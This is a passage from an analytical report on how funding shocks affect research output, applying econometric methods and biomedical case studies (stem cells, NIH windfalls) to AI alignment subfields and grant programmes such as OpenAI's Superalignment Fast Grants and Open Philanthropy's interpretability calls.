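The field's growth is too erratic to extrapolate with much confidence. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024. At that growth rate, there would have been about 2,100 in 2025, but there were 1,282. An evaluator who applied the trend-adjusted formula to a grant made at the end of 2024 would conclude that the grant had reduced the field's output by more than 800 papers, while one who ignored the trend would credit it with 702 extra papers.

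New models and tools often arrive at about the same time as new funding. If a funder had made a large interpretability grant in May 2026, when Anthropic published Natural Language Autoencoders, the following year's papers would reflect both. Comparing interpretability with scalable oversight would not separate the two effects, because the autoencoders mainly help people who study activations. AI agents cause a similar problem. They are most useful where they can measure their progress with a score, as in weak-to-strong generalisation, and less useful in agent foundations. If weak-to-strong generalisation received a grant, comparing it with agent foundations would attribute some of the agents' effect to the grant.

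Researchers may also react before the money arrives. If a fund announces in March that it will pay for work on control from September, some people will start pilot experiments in April to strengthen their applications. Their papers then raise the "before" figure and make the grant look less effective. Others may put off a project until they can be paid, which has the opposite effect. Abadie advises dating the shock from before anyone could have reacted, in this case March. This does little harm if nobody reacted early, because synthetic control estimates a separate effect for each period and the early months will show none.

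How long to wait for results depends on what the money buys. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that most of a football windfall reached research budgets in the next fiscal year, and that patents and licences rose within that year. University administrators told them that spare money often goes to promising projects that have stalled for lack of funds. A grant for computing time could produce results as quickly for an interpretability team that has already designed an experiment. But a doctoral student who starts in 2026 may not publish her best work until 2030. Evaluators who count papers after a year will miss most of her contribution, and by 2030 several other shocks will have hit the subfield. They could look at early signs such as hiring and preprints, although a preprint is weak evidence that a result will hold up.

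### Where the money goes

A grant may raise a subfield's resources by less than its full amount, because it can displace money or work that would have come from elsewhere. *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, on the growth of American defence research, warns that federal money could replace private spending in some areas.

Suppose the government adds $2 million to an interpretability budget of $10 million, and a foundation responds by moving $1.5 million of its own contribution to other causes. Resources rise by 5 per cent, and with an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by about 1.5 per cent. An evaluator who counts only the grant will think resources rose by 20 per cent, estimate an elasticity of 0.08, and conclude that funding has little effect on output.

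Higher salaries can absorb much of what remains. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* argues that a good part of any new American government research money goes to higher wages for existing researchers, because most research spending goes on salaries and the supply of scientists responds little to pay. This could easily happen in alignment research, where non-profit organisations compete with AI companies for the same machine learning researchers. If a subfield's budget rises by 50 per cent but salaries rise by 20 per cent, it can hire only 25 per cent more people. An elasticity of 0.3 with respect to staff then becomes 0.17 with respect to money. The lower figure is the right one for estimating what a grant will achieve, but it understates how much more the subfield would produce with more researchers.

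Some of the new people will come from the subfield that serves as the comparison. If researchers who write ten papers a year move from scalable oversight to interpretability, interpretability gains ten papers a year and scalable oversight loses ten. The difference-in-differences estimate is then 20 papers a year, although the two subfields together produce no more than before.

Spillovers can also hide a real effect. Suppose a grant to interpretability pays for a tool that AI control researchers use to monitor models. Output in AI control also rises, so subtracting that increase understates the grant's effect. Abadie describes the same problem in a study of how reunification affected the West German economy. It compared West Germany with a synthetic version built partly from Austria, so if reunification also hurt Austria, the study underestimated the harm to West Germany.

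Abadie's remedy is to leave out any comparison group that the shock may have affected. But the groups most exposed to spillovers are often the most similar ones, so the remaining groups may be a poor match. For example, agent foundations is unlikely to be affected much by a new interpretability tool, but it is a poor guide to how many interpretability papers would have been published without the tool.

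### Shocks that follow from progress

The most serious threat to this comparison is that progress can attract funding, as it probably did with emergent misalignment. Funding and papers would both jump, and comparing the subfield with its own past would not show whether the funding produced the papers. Furman and colleagues argue that if funding changes in response to scientific progress, any attempt to credit the change with later progress is specious.

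The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose a subfield normally publishes 100 papers a year, has a lucky year with 120, and receives a grant as a reward. If it returns to 100 the next year, the grant appears to have reduced its output by 20 papers.

Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which ways of selecting recipients are compatible with parallel trends. An evaluator who can assume little about how the funder chose the recipients has to assume more about how the recipients' output would have changed over time. For alignment research, records of the funder's reasons, such as minutes from a grant committee, could therefore be as informative as another year of paper counts.

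Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* contrasts research spending that a government raises because of a recession with spending on space technology driven by rivalry with the Soviet Union. Recessions also affect productivity directly, so the space spending is a better test of how research affects productivity. Changes in university funding that follow football results are a better test still, because a team's success doesn't depend on how promising its university's research is. The equivalent in alignment research would be a donor who loses a fortune for unrelated reasons, or a company that closes a research team to save money. When a funder selects the most promising applicants, comparing those just above the cut-off with those just below it is likely to be more reliable than comparing whole subfields over time.

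If a new benchmark attracts a funder, the term g × change in checkability no longer disappears, and the estimated elasticity will include the benchmark's contribution.

### Why one shock is not enough

If none of these things goes wrong and a funding shock in interpretability gives a reliable elasticity of 0.3, the estimate would show that money raises output there, but not whether checkability matters. The subtraction removes checkability from the equation, so the estimate would be the same whether g were 0 or 10.

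The most practical way to learn about checkability is to find two funding shocks, one in a subfield whose results are easy to check and one in a subfield whose results are hard to check, and compare the elasticities estimated from each. This still compares subfields, but it is much better than comparing their totals, because estimating an elasticity within each subfield removes differences in size and in the work each paper takes.

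The two explanations predict different patterns, as does a third possibility, that there are too few experienced researchers to supervise newcomers. The table gives the elasticity that each predicts for results that hold up and prove useful.

| What holds progress back | Easy-to-check subfields | Hard-to-check subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of resources | Clearly above 0 | Clearly above 0 |
| Difficulty of checking results | Clearly above 0 | Close to 0 |
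| Lack of mentors | Low at first, higher after some years | Low at first, higher after some years |

Measuring how much the number of papers changes with funding would not be enough. Filling in the column for hard-to-check subfields also requires someone to judge which results held up, which is difficult in those subfields. Waiting several years would help, because some errors come to light over time.

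Two shocks would also be too few. With an error like the one in the worked example, a shock that doubles a subfield's resources gives an elasticity with a standard error of about 0.2. The difference between two such elasticities has a standard error of about 0.3, so if the true values were 0.3 and 0, the gap would be only about one standard error. Raising that to two standard errors would take about four independent doublings in each kind of subfield, which is a lot for a field this young.

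The shocks should also be similar in size. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) shows that when two groups receive different doses, the difference in their results mixes the effect of the larger dose with any difference in how the groups would have responded to the same dose. This comparison aims to measure the second effect, not the first, which is the usual target. If interpretability's funding rises by 10 per cent and that of agent foundations triples, agent foundations may show a lower elasticity because it received more money than it could quickly use. Someone could easily mistake this for an effect of checkability.

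A shortage of mentors is even easier to mistake for an effect of poor checkability. Tabakovic and Wollmann assume that faculty and facilities stay fixed in the short run, so their elasticity of 0.28 measures what extra research money achieves with the same senior people. The figure might well be higher if the faculty grew along with the budget. If the eight people in agent foundations could each supervise two newcomers, a grant that paid for 30 newcomers would leave 14 without a supervisor. Much of their work might fail even if results in agent foundations were easy to check. The measured elasticity would then be low, as the checkability explanation also predicts.

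Time should help distinguish a shortage of mentors from difficulty in checking results. Some newcomers will become mentors, so a shortage should ease after several years, but results will not become easier to check unless somebody finds a better method. Grants that free experienced researchers from teaching and fundraising should also help distinguish the two, because they require no new mentors. If these researchers' useful output still failed to rise, a lack of mentors could not be the reason, and difficulty in checking results would become a more likely one.

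## What funding shocks have shown in other sciences

Most of the best evidence on funding shocks comes from American biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), its largest funder, scores applications and records which ones it funds, and economists can link those records to later papers and patents. Within biomedicine, stem cell research is the closest parallel to an alignment subfield. It was small and new, and politicians and voters changed its funding twice within four years.

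### Two shocks to stem cell research

In 1998 a group at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Researchers had to destroy embryos to obtain them, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. The government had never made a grant for this research, and scientists could still study new cell lines with private or state money if they kept that work in separate laboratories. ITIF's *Federal Funding for R&D*, a commentary from an American think tank, is therefore wrong to call the policy a ban. The policy was a shock because it gave scientists less than they had expected when the NIH invited proposals a year earlier, under President Clinton.

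Furman and colleagues tracked citations to 16 core papers on embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, their main comparison field. They counted citations by American and foreign authors separately. Both fields took off in the United States in 1998, and scientists can't easily switch between them. If citations by American authors fell relative to those by foreign authors in stem cell research but not in RNA interference, the policy is a plausible reason.

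In their published abstract, Furman and colleagues estimate that American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The gap was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant.

Rich universities led the recovery. The 25 leading American universities fell about 33 per cent behind on average but caught up almost completely after 2003. Other American institutions fell 46 per cent behind and only partly caught up. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. An evaluator who looked only at 2007 might have concluded that money made no difference, because other money had replaced the lost funding.

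The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. American output was already 51 per cent below expectation in 2001. Furman and colleagues say that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so a policy announced that August can hardly explain the shortfall. They attribute it to uncertainty after the presidential election, but the election was not decided until December 2000, and most papers published in the first half of 2001 must have been under way by then. Some of the fall probably had another cause.

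The estimated effect also depends on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues compared embryonic stem cells with adult and animal stem cells, they found a significant gap only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could switch between kinds of stem cell. But switching away from embryonic cells would have raised American output in the comparison group and widened the gap, so it doesn't explain why they found no significant gap in other years. Perhaps the policy also hurt research on adult and animal stem cells, since many laboratories used several kinds, or perhaps American stem cell research was losing ground anyway.

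In November 2004, California's voters approved a $3 billion state stem cell programme in response to the federal limits. According to Scientific American's *California Bets Big on Stem Cell Research*, the programme could provide up to $350 million a year, whereas the NIH spent less than $25 million on embryonic stem cells and more than $380 million on adult ones in fiscal 2003. Few funding shocks can have been larger relative to existing resources.

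The state's 20 per cent gain in publications looks modest next to that. If its laboratories had been receiving a fifth of the NIH's roughly $405 million a year, or $81 million (the share is a guess), another $300 million would multiply their resources by 4.7. That implies an output elasticity of log 1.2 ÷ log 4.7, or about 0.12. Even if they had been receiving all of the NIH's money, the elasticity would be only 0.33. The true elasticity may be higher, because this calculation ignores private funding and assumes that the new money arrived at once. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows state science policy, dates the start of the programme to 2006.

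The extra papers seem to have been as good as the others. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* reports little evidence that the average quality of California's publications changed, judged by their citations and text. If the money had only produced papers that nobody could use, average quality should have fallen. This is some of the best evidence that funding can produce real progress, although it comes from a field where other laboratories can repeat an experiment.

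The California estimate is weaker evidence about what the money did for science as a whole. PBS NewsHour's *California takes lead in stem cell research scientist recruitment* reports that after the vote, California recruited top scientists faster than any other state. If some of them came from states in the synthetic control, the measured effect is larger than the gain to the country.

Other states ran smaller programmes. Connecticut planned to spend $100 million over ten years from 2006, and Maryland and New York followed in 2007 and 2008. Because the programmes started at different times, a single event elsewhere in the field is unlikely to explain a rise in stem cell papers in every state. Georgia Tech describes a study that compared the geography of American stem cell papers with that of papers in fields that states had not targeted. Aaron Levine, a public policy professor there, says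 that state programmes led to more stem cell papers, in some cases dramatically more.

### The price of a change of topic

California could recruit people who already worked on stem cells, but a funder who wants to build up a neglected subfield may have to persuade scientists to change topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies how much money this takes, using NIH calls that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours.

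NIH staff told Myers that some of these topics come from requests in Congress and others fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Since the topics aren't chosen at random, he measured the effect of a grant by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. He had 4,949 applications to targeted calls and 29,488 to ordinary open competitions.

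Winners of targeted grants published more than unsuccessful applicants, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. But Myers found that both effects faded after four to five years. A study that stopped after three years would have suggested that the NIH had permanently moved researchers into a new area.

Myers then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much money it would take to get them to change direction. About 140,000 scientists could have applied, and in a typical call about one in 1,800 did. Scientists were far more likely to apply if their past work was close to the topic. According to an American Economic Association summary of the study, being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. More prize money also attracted applicants, so he could calculate how much extra money would make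 up for a given distance from a scientist's earlier work.

He estimates that a scientist would expect about $4 million in return for a 30 per cent change in research direction, more than the NIH pays under any of its common grants. In the appendix, he puts the price of a change of one standard deviation at a fourfold increase in funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post with the abstract of an earlier draft, gives this increase as an extra $1 million a year.

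One standard deviation is not a large move. In an example from the appendix, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For the virologist's next project, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and developing a DNA vaccine for the monkey equivalent of HIV.

These prices are extrapolations, since nobody offered a scientist $4 million to change topic and the calls were for less than that in total. Scientists also make changes of 30 per cent fairly often, presumably when they want to. According to the abstract of the published paper, targeted calls may be worth their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists.

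Some of the cost of changing topics may not apply to alignment. Single pieces of biomedical equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, but a machine learning researcher can often use the same computers and programming skills for interpretability. A mathematician who moves into agent foundations needs no equipment, but may have to give up years of specialised knowledge. If closeness to a researcher's existing work matters as much as Myers found, a call for proposals will mostly attract people whose work was already close to the topic, and some subfields have many more such people than others.

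### Windfalls from a ranking rule

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found a source of luck in the NIH's rules. A committee of specialists in, say, cell signalling ranks the applications in its field. Each application then goes to an institute responsible for a disease, which funds applications from all the committees in order of rank until its money runs out.

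Suppose two applications on cell signalling rank in the 15th percentile, where lower is better. One concerns cancer and the other heart disease. If the cancer institute happens to receive many highly ranked applications from other committees that year, its money may run out at the 14th percentile, while the heart institute's lasts until the 16th. Research on cell signalling in heart disease then gets a windfall, although the specialists ranked it no higher than the cancer research.

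Azoulay and colleagues added up such windfalls for each combination of disease, scientific field and year, and looked for later patents by drug and biotechnology companies. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more patents, or about one for every two to three grants. They counted all patents in the area, including those that didn't cite NIH-funded work, so the total would not have risen if public money had merely displaced private research.

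Patents are a better sign of usefulness than papers, because a company that applies for one usually hopes to make money from it. Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address. Azoulay and colleagues point out that earlier studies missed these patents because they looked for results only within the same disease. According to ITIF, one of those studies, by Blume-Kohout, found that 10 per cent more NIH funding led to 4.5 per cent more drugs entering their first human trials, not counting any benefit to other diseases.

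Their design works because it covers many research areas over 33 years, from 1980 to 2012. Each windfall alone is too small to show anything. They also compare whole research areas, which is closer to the question about subfields than comparing individual applicants. Comparing applicants is still informative about single grants. For example, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) found that a grant of about $1.7 million produced one extra paper in five years.

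### Delayed money and threatened money

A funding shock can severely disrupt a laboratory without visibly affecting its papers. Tham (2020), in *Science, Interrupted*, studied laboratories whose main NIH grant was renewed more than 30 days late. He used the financial records of 31 universities to compare their spending with that of laboratories whose renewal arrived on time.

Laboratories with only one such grant spent an average of 26 per cent less per month over two years, and 94 per cent less in the worst month. They began to cut back before the old grant ran out and took about nine months after that to catch up. Laboratories with several grants kept their total spending stable. Rich universities likewise coped better with the limits on stem cell funding. The effect of a funding cut therefore depends on how many other funders a group has.

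Tham's estimates for publications are too imprecise to show whether the delays reduced output. This is not surprising, because at an elasticity of 0.3, spending 26 per cent less would reduce output by about 9 per cent, or less than half a paper a year for a laboratory that usually publishes five. The NIH may also have first renewed the projects it thought best, although interrupted laboratories had not been on a worse publishing trend beforehand. Tham could have concluded very little from papers alone, but the monthly spending data showed what happened and when.

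When funding increases, some of the money goes to higher pay, as Goolsbee argues in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Spending can therefore be misleading, so an evaluator should also count the people a grant adds.

Researchers may also change what they work on when they only fear losing funding. In early 2025 American agencies began screening research grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis", and newspapers published lists of the words. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines how economists responded, using 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. It compares economists at American universities that rely heavily on federal research money with economists at universities that rely on it less and with economists in Britain.

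At the more dependent universities, the share of papers that used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the less dependent ones. About half of the fall came from papers whose main question was about one of these topics, so economists seem to have changed their subjects as well as their wording. The share also fell among papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding, which suggests that people censored themselves. Rohner and colleagues found no drop in the total number of papers at the more dependent universities relative to the others, so a count of papers would have missed the response.

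The result depends somewhat on how Rohner and colleagues classify authors. When they assigned each economist to a group by her own university instead of her whole team's, the fall was only 1.2 points and no longer statistically significant. The threat also came with wider political pressure, so it was not purely a funding shock. Still, the result is a reason to look at topics as well as totals. Economists usually post working papers before peer review, so Rohner and colleagues could see a response within 18 months. Preprints could make this possible in alignment research too.

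This is consistent with Myers's finding that changes of direction are expensive, because dropping a topic is much easier than learning a new one, particularly for a researcher with other projects to turn to. Threats may therefore drive researchers out of a subfield faster than grants can attract them.

### Fewer papers when money is plentiful?

Lerchenmueller's *Does more money lead to more innovation?* (2018) seems to contradict most of this evidence. He studied the doubling of the NIH's budget around the turn of the century. Scientists who won their first major NIH grant towards the end of the doubling published 14 per cent fewer papers over the next five years than earlier winners' records would suggest. Their papers received 16 per cent fewer citations and were 9 per cent less novel, as measured by new combinations of scientific content. He thinks easier funding led the best scientists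 to choose safer projects.

The comparison is indirect. Lerchenmueller matched the winners in each period with similar scientists who had not yet won a major grant, 14,547 people in all, and asked whether the winners' advantage had shrunk. That advantage could shrink because the winners did worse or because the others did better. With the budget doubled, many of the others may have received smaller grants or won a major grant soon afterwards.

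Suppose, with invented numbers, that early winners wrote 20 papers in five years and matched scientists without a major grant wrote 15. Late winners also wrote 20, but their matched scientists wrote 17.5 because they had more money too. The winners' advantage falls from 33 per cent to 14 per cent. Late winners then appear about 14 per cent less productive than early winners (1.143 ÷ 1.333 = 0.86), although both groups wrote the same number of papers and only the matched scientists' output changed.

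This could also explain why Lerchenmueller found a reduction 1.7 to 3 times as large among top scientists. When money was plentiful, the strongest scientists without a major grant were probably the most likely to find other funding, so the advantage of winning a grant would shrink most among top scientists.

Timing is another problem, because the late winners did most of the work he counted after the budget had stopped doubling. Funding was easy to get when they applied, but not necessarily while they did the research. He also has only one budget expansion to study, and anything else that changed in biomedicine between the two periods could have affected the result.

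Even if late winners each wrote fewer papers, there could have been many more winners. The average annual grant grew by about 16 per cent, so a doubled budget could pay for about 72 per cent more grants if the NIH divided its money as before. If each winner wrote 14 per cent fewer papers, the winners together would still write almost 50 per cent more, although some of those papers would have appeared without the grants. The paper is therefore weak evidence that money reduces output. It is still plausible that easy money encourages safe projects, and alignment funders could test this by checking whether the topics they support become more alike as their budgets grow.

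### A checklist for alignment cases

No study here meets every condition for a convincing result. The main California study examined an enormous funding shock but had only one treated state, while Azoulay and colleagues studied a great many windfalls that were each small.

Larger funding shocks can partly make up for having fewer of them, and vice versa. In the worked example from the previous section, a subfield's output had a typical error of about 14 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.3, doubling resources raises output by 23 per cent, so averaging two independent doublings would make the effect about twice its error. A 30 per cent increase in resources raises output by only 8 per cent, so reaching the same ratio would take about 12 independent increases.

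Nearly all of this evidence comes from biomedicine, where experiments can show that a result is wrong. It supports the view that money increases output where people can check the results, but it doesn't show whether the same is true where they can't. The checklist therefore adds a measure of use to the conditions that made these studies informative.

| Condition | Question to ask of an alignment case | Example from another science |
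|---|---|---|
| Large dose | Did the subfield's total resources change a great deal, after allowing for other funders and higher pay? | California's $3 billion for stem cells |
| Outside cause | Would the money have changed even if the subfield had made no recent progress? | The NIH ranking rule that Azoulay and colleagues used |
| Known date | When did researchers first expect the change? | Laboratories that cut spending before their grants expired, in the study by Tham |
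| Many units | How many separate subfields, teams or grants had a shock, and did some have it earlier than others? | The thousands of applications that Myers compared |
| Sound comparison | Is there similar research that the money did not affect, directly or through staff who moved? | RNA interference, in the study by Furman and colleagues |
| Years of data | Are there several years before the shock, and at least five after it? | Grant effects that faded after four to five years |
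| A measure of use | Did anyone outside the subfield rely on the results? | Patents by drug companies |

If a study has too few units or too small a change in funding, its estimate is imprecise, but data from later shocks can improve it. It is worse if the money came because the subfield was already succeeding, since more cases of the same kind will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

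## Calls for proposals in alignment research

A call for proposals has a date, a list of topics and usually a budget, so calls are the easiest funding shocks to find in alignment research. Five calls since 2021 have been large enough, or narrow enough, to be worth treating as natural experiments. It is much harder to find out who received the money and what they did with it.

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

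OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* dates the call to 14 December 2023. Academic laboratories, non-profit organisations and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, applicants needed no experience in alignment, and the company was looking for newcomers. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks.

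The University of Virginia's *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next Generation AI Systems* reports that OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or 1.9 per cent. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) also gives an acceptance rate below 2 per cent. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million, the average grant was $200,000.

A search in October 2026 found no public list of the 50 winners and no collection of papers acknowledging the money. Virginia and Oxford do identify their winners. Yu Meng at Virginia received $200,000 to study, among other things, how models can learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistently labelled data. Oxford's grant pays for Constantin Venhoff's doctoral research in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms inside a model.

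The winners probably published papers, because OpenAI expected them to make their results public by the end of the grant. Searching the acknowledgements of alignment papers for the programme's name would probably find many of them. These papers would show what the winners wrote with the funding, but estimating what they would have written without it would require a comparison group, such as the rejected applicants.

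Project grants ran for one to two years, according to the University of Technology Sydney's notice *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*. A project that began in April 2024 would have ended between April 2025 and April 2026. Few alignment papers from 2024 can be results of the programme, even if many of them deal with its topics.

The grants were small relative to the field as a whole. If $1 million pays five researchers for a year, $10 million pays for 50 researcher-years, or about 33 people for 18 months. Assuming that the field had 450 full-time staff in 2024, halfway between the figures for 2022 and 2025, the grants added 7 per cent to its staff. With an output elasticity of 0.3, that would raise output by about 2 per cent, or about 12 papers, given Silva's count of 580 for 2024.

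Some of the $10 million may also have displaced other funding. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that at least half of it came from Schmidt Futures, one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. If Schmidt Futures would have given part of that to alignment research anyway, the field gained less than $10 million.

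Other money arrived at about the same time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that AI developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, with OpenAI among the contributors. An evaluator who credited every change after that winter to the Fast Grants would ignore about half of the new money.

### A new research problem in the same month

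The first topic on OpenAI's list was weak-to-strong generalisation, which the company introduced in a paper published with the call. Five of the paper's twelve authors are also credited on the call. OpenAI was therefore inviting outsiders to work on a problem that its staff had just shown to be workable.

Burns and colleagues write that most earlier research on supervising AI systems more capable than people had consisted of either theory and toy problems or experiments on current models, which people can still supervise. Their new experiment required only two models of different sizes, and neither had to be among the best available. It used no human raters, so results came back quickly, and OpenAI released the code. A doctoral student with modest computing power could start immediately and compare their score with OpenAI's.

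Resources and the ease of checking results therefore increased together, so comparing weak-to-strong research before and after December 2023 shows only their combined effect. Subtracting the growth of another subfield would isolate the effect of the money only if that subfield had received a similar new experiment but no money.

At least one group started without waiting for a grant. Researchers at Beijing Jiaotong University had posted a follow-up to OpenAI's paper by early February 2024, before applications had closed. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether several weak supervisors work better than one, using GPT-2, an old family of small language models, on science exam questions.

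In their main experiment they trained 17 copies of the smallest model on different random samples of the questions and combined the copies' answers. This raised the supervisor's accuracy from 66.1 to 68.9 per cent. The models that learned from it gained less, and the largest gained nothing:

| Student model | Accuracy with one supervisor | Accuracy with 17 combined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.9% | 67.8% |
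| GPT-2 large | 67.6% | 68.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.2% | 68.2% |

They also tried training each new supervisor to focus on the questions that earlier ones got wrong. The largest student then did slightly worse than with a single supervisor.

Even the gains in the table may be noise. A single copy of the smallest model scored 66.1 per cent in one experiment and 68.5 per cent in the other, a difference larger than any student's gain. Sang and colleagues call their results an initial validation, which seems fair.

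The researchers may have hoped for a grant when they wrote the paper, but no grant can have paid for it. A new problem, perhaps with the prospect of money, was enough to produce research. One paper doesn't show how much of the later work would have appeared anyway.

The prospect of money may itself have had a large effect. OpenAI turned down about 2,650 proposals, and writing one takes enough thought that some of the rejected applicants must have held on to their ideas. If one in ten went ahead without the grant, that would be 265 projects, more than five times the number OpenAI funded. A rise in alignment papers after the call could then be due more to the announcement than to the grants.

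The call could still be informative if OpenAI published its awards by topic. The call also invited work on interpretability and scalable oversight, and OpenAI published no comparable new experiment in either subfield that month. If the winners in those subfields increased their output as much as the winners in weak-to-strong generalisation, the money would be the more likely cause of the increase in weak-to-strong work, whereas a much smaller increase would make the new experiment the more likely cause.

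Besides funding, OpenAI planned to offer grant winners office hours with its researchers and a shared online workspace. These may not have lasted, since the company later dissolved its Superalignment team (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, 2026).

Whatever its cause, early interest in weak-to-strong generalisation does not seem to have made it a large subfield. Arb Research listed only four outputs on the topic for the year to November 2025, when many of the grants should have been producing results. The true number is surely higher, because the survey was quick and could easily have missed academic papers.

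### Open Philanthropy's 2021 request

Interpretability is easier to study in one respect, because people had worked on it for years before these calls. In October 2021 the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) requested proposals in several areas of alignment. Chris Olah, one of the best-known interpretability researchers, wrote the part titled *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021). He wanted research that turns the parameters of a trained network into algorithms people can understand, so that auditors can find problems nobody thought to test for.

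Olah also wrote that nobody yet fully understood any non-trivial neural network. Researchers had come closest with InceptionV1, an image classifier, by reverse-engineering about 30 per cent of its neurons. The largest circuit anyone had worked out was a group of connected neurons that detect curves. It had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than a language model.

These figures are a better baseline than a count of papers because they measure what the money was supposed to produce. An evaluator could ask how much of a current language model researchers can explain to the same standard. One of the standards Olah proposed, which is demanding and easy to check, is that someone who understands a network should be able to rebuild it with handwritten weights, without consulting the original.

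Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the request, set a deadline of 10 January 2022 and a limit of $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports awards of $14,459,002, made in April 2022. A later version of the page raises the total to $15,700,072 and lists 23 recipients, five of them under interpretability: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse.

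Open Philanthropy doesn't say how much each of the five received, but at the average of about $680,000 they would have had $3.4 million in total, or $1.7 million a year. *A genealogy of AI safety* itemises only $1 million in interpretability grants, so it probably left out most of this money or filed it under another heading. If it left out all $3.4 million, interpretability's papers per grant dollar would fall from 37 times the field's average to about eight times.

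$1.7 million pays for eight or nine researchers for a year. If interpretability had a fifth of the field's staff in 2022, as it did in 2025, it had about 60 people, and the grants added 14 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.3, that would increase output by 4 per cent. Interpretability accounts for 35 per cent of the safety papers in Silva's counts, which would be about 56 papers in 2023. A 4 per cent increase would add about two papers, but a count of 56 typically varies by seven or eight by chance.

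Silva's counts also begin in 2020, only two years before the awards, so they hardly establish an earlier trend to compare with later interpretability work. The number of safety papers jumped by 420 in 2024, when the two-year grants were ending, but even ten extra papers from each of the five laboratories would explain only 50 of these. The success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, probably did far more than the grants to attract researchers to language models.

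Interest in interpretability was rising before the money arrived. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he was significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and he gives Olah much of the credit. If funders had changed their minds for the same reason, the request for proposals was a response to progress.

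An evaluator can at least track the five named recipients and compare their interpretability papers with their other work before and after April 2022. Suppose a professor published two papers a year on interpretability and eight on other subjects, and the grant changed this to five and five. Most funders of alignment research would be content with the three extra alignment papers a year, even though her total stayed the same and she published three fewer on other subjects.

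Later grants complicate even this comparison. Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern University another $562,128 over two years for Bau's research on language models. Both grants may have contributed to his papers from that period, and he may have received the second because the first went well.

### Interpretability calls in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was more ambitious. The funder planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and accepted applications until 15 April 2025. Seven of the areas come under model transparency, which is mostly interpretability. They include monitoring a model through its activations and building benchmarks for interpretability methods.

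If a third of the money went to those seven areas, it would pay for about 67 researcher-years. Over two years, that is 33 people at a time, or 27 per cent of the 122 interpretability staff in the 2025 head count. The predicted gain in output is about 7 per cent, half the typical error of 14 per cent in the earlier worked example. This is the largest increase in interpretability funding that can be estimated from these calls, and its effect would still be too small to detect in a single subfield.

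Model transparency may have received less than the guessed third of the funding. It covered seven of the 21 areas, but only one of the eight areas that Open Philanthropy marked as favourites. Open Philanthropy also set a high bar for proposals in one of the seven, the design of more transparent models. A search turns up no breakdown of the awards by area, so nobody outside the funder can replace the guess with an actual figure.

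Open Philanthropy described its request for proposals as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for funding. Money offered for this reason is closer to an outside cause than money that follows a breakthrough. But Open Philanthropy also said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Promising subfields would presumably send better applications, so the amount of funding would depend on how promising the research already was.

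The benchmarks create the same difficulty as the weak-to-strong experiment, because good ones would make interpretability research easier to check just as its funding rose. A funder who wants useful research should probably pay for both the benchmarks and the interpretability work, but funding them one at a time would make it easier for an evaluator to tell which matters.

Comparing Open Philanthropy's two requests gives some evidence on whether earlier interpretability research was useful. In 2021 Olah hoped that reverse engineering would let auditors catch unexpected problems. By 2025 the number of papers had multiplied, but Open Philanthropy wrote that real-world applications were limited and that interpretability had rarely beaten methods that ignore a model's internals. It asked for new ways of finding the concepts inside a model, beyond sparse autoencoders, by then the most widely studied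 approach.

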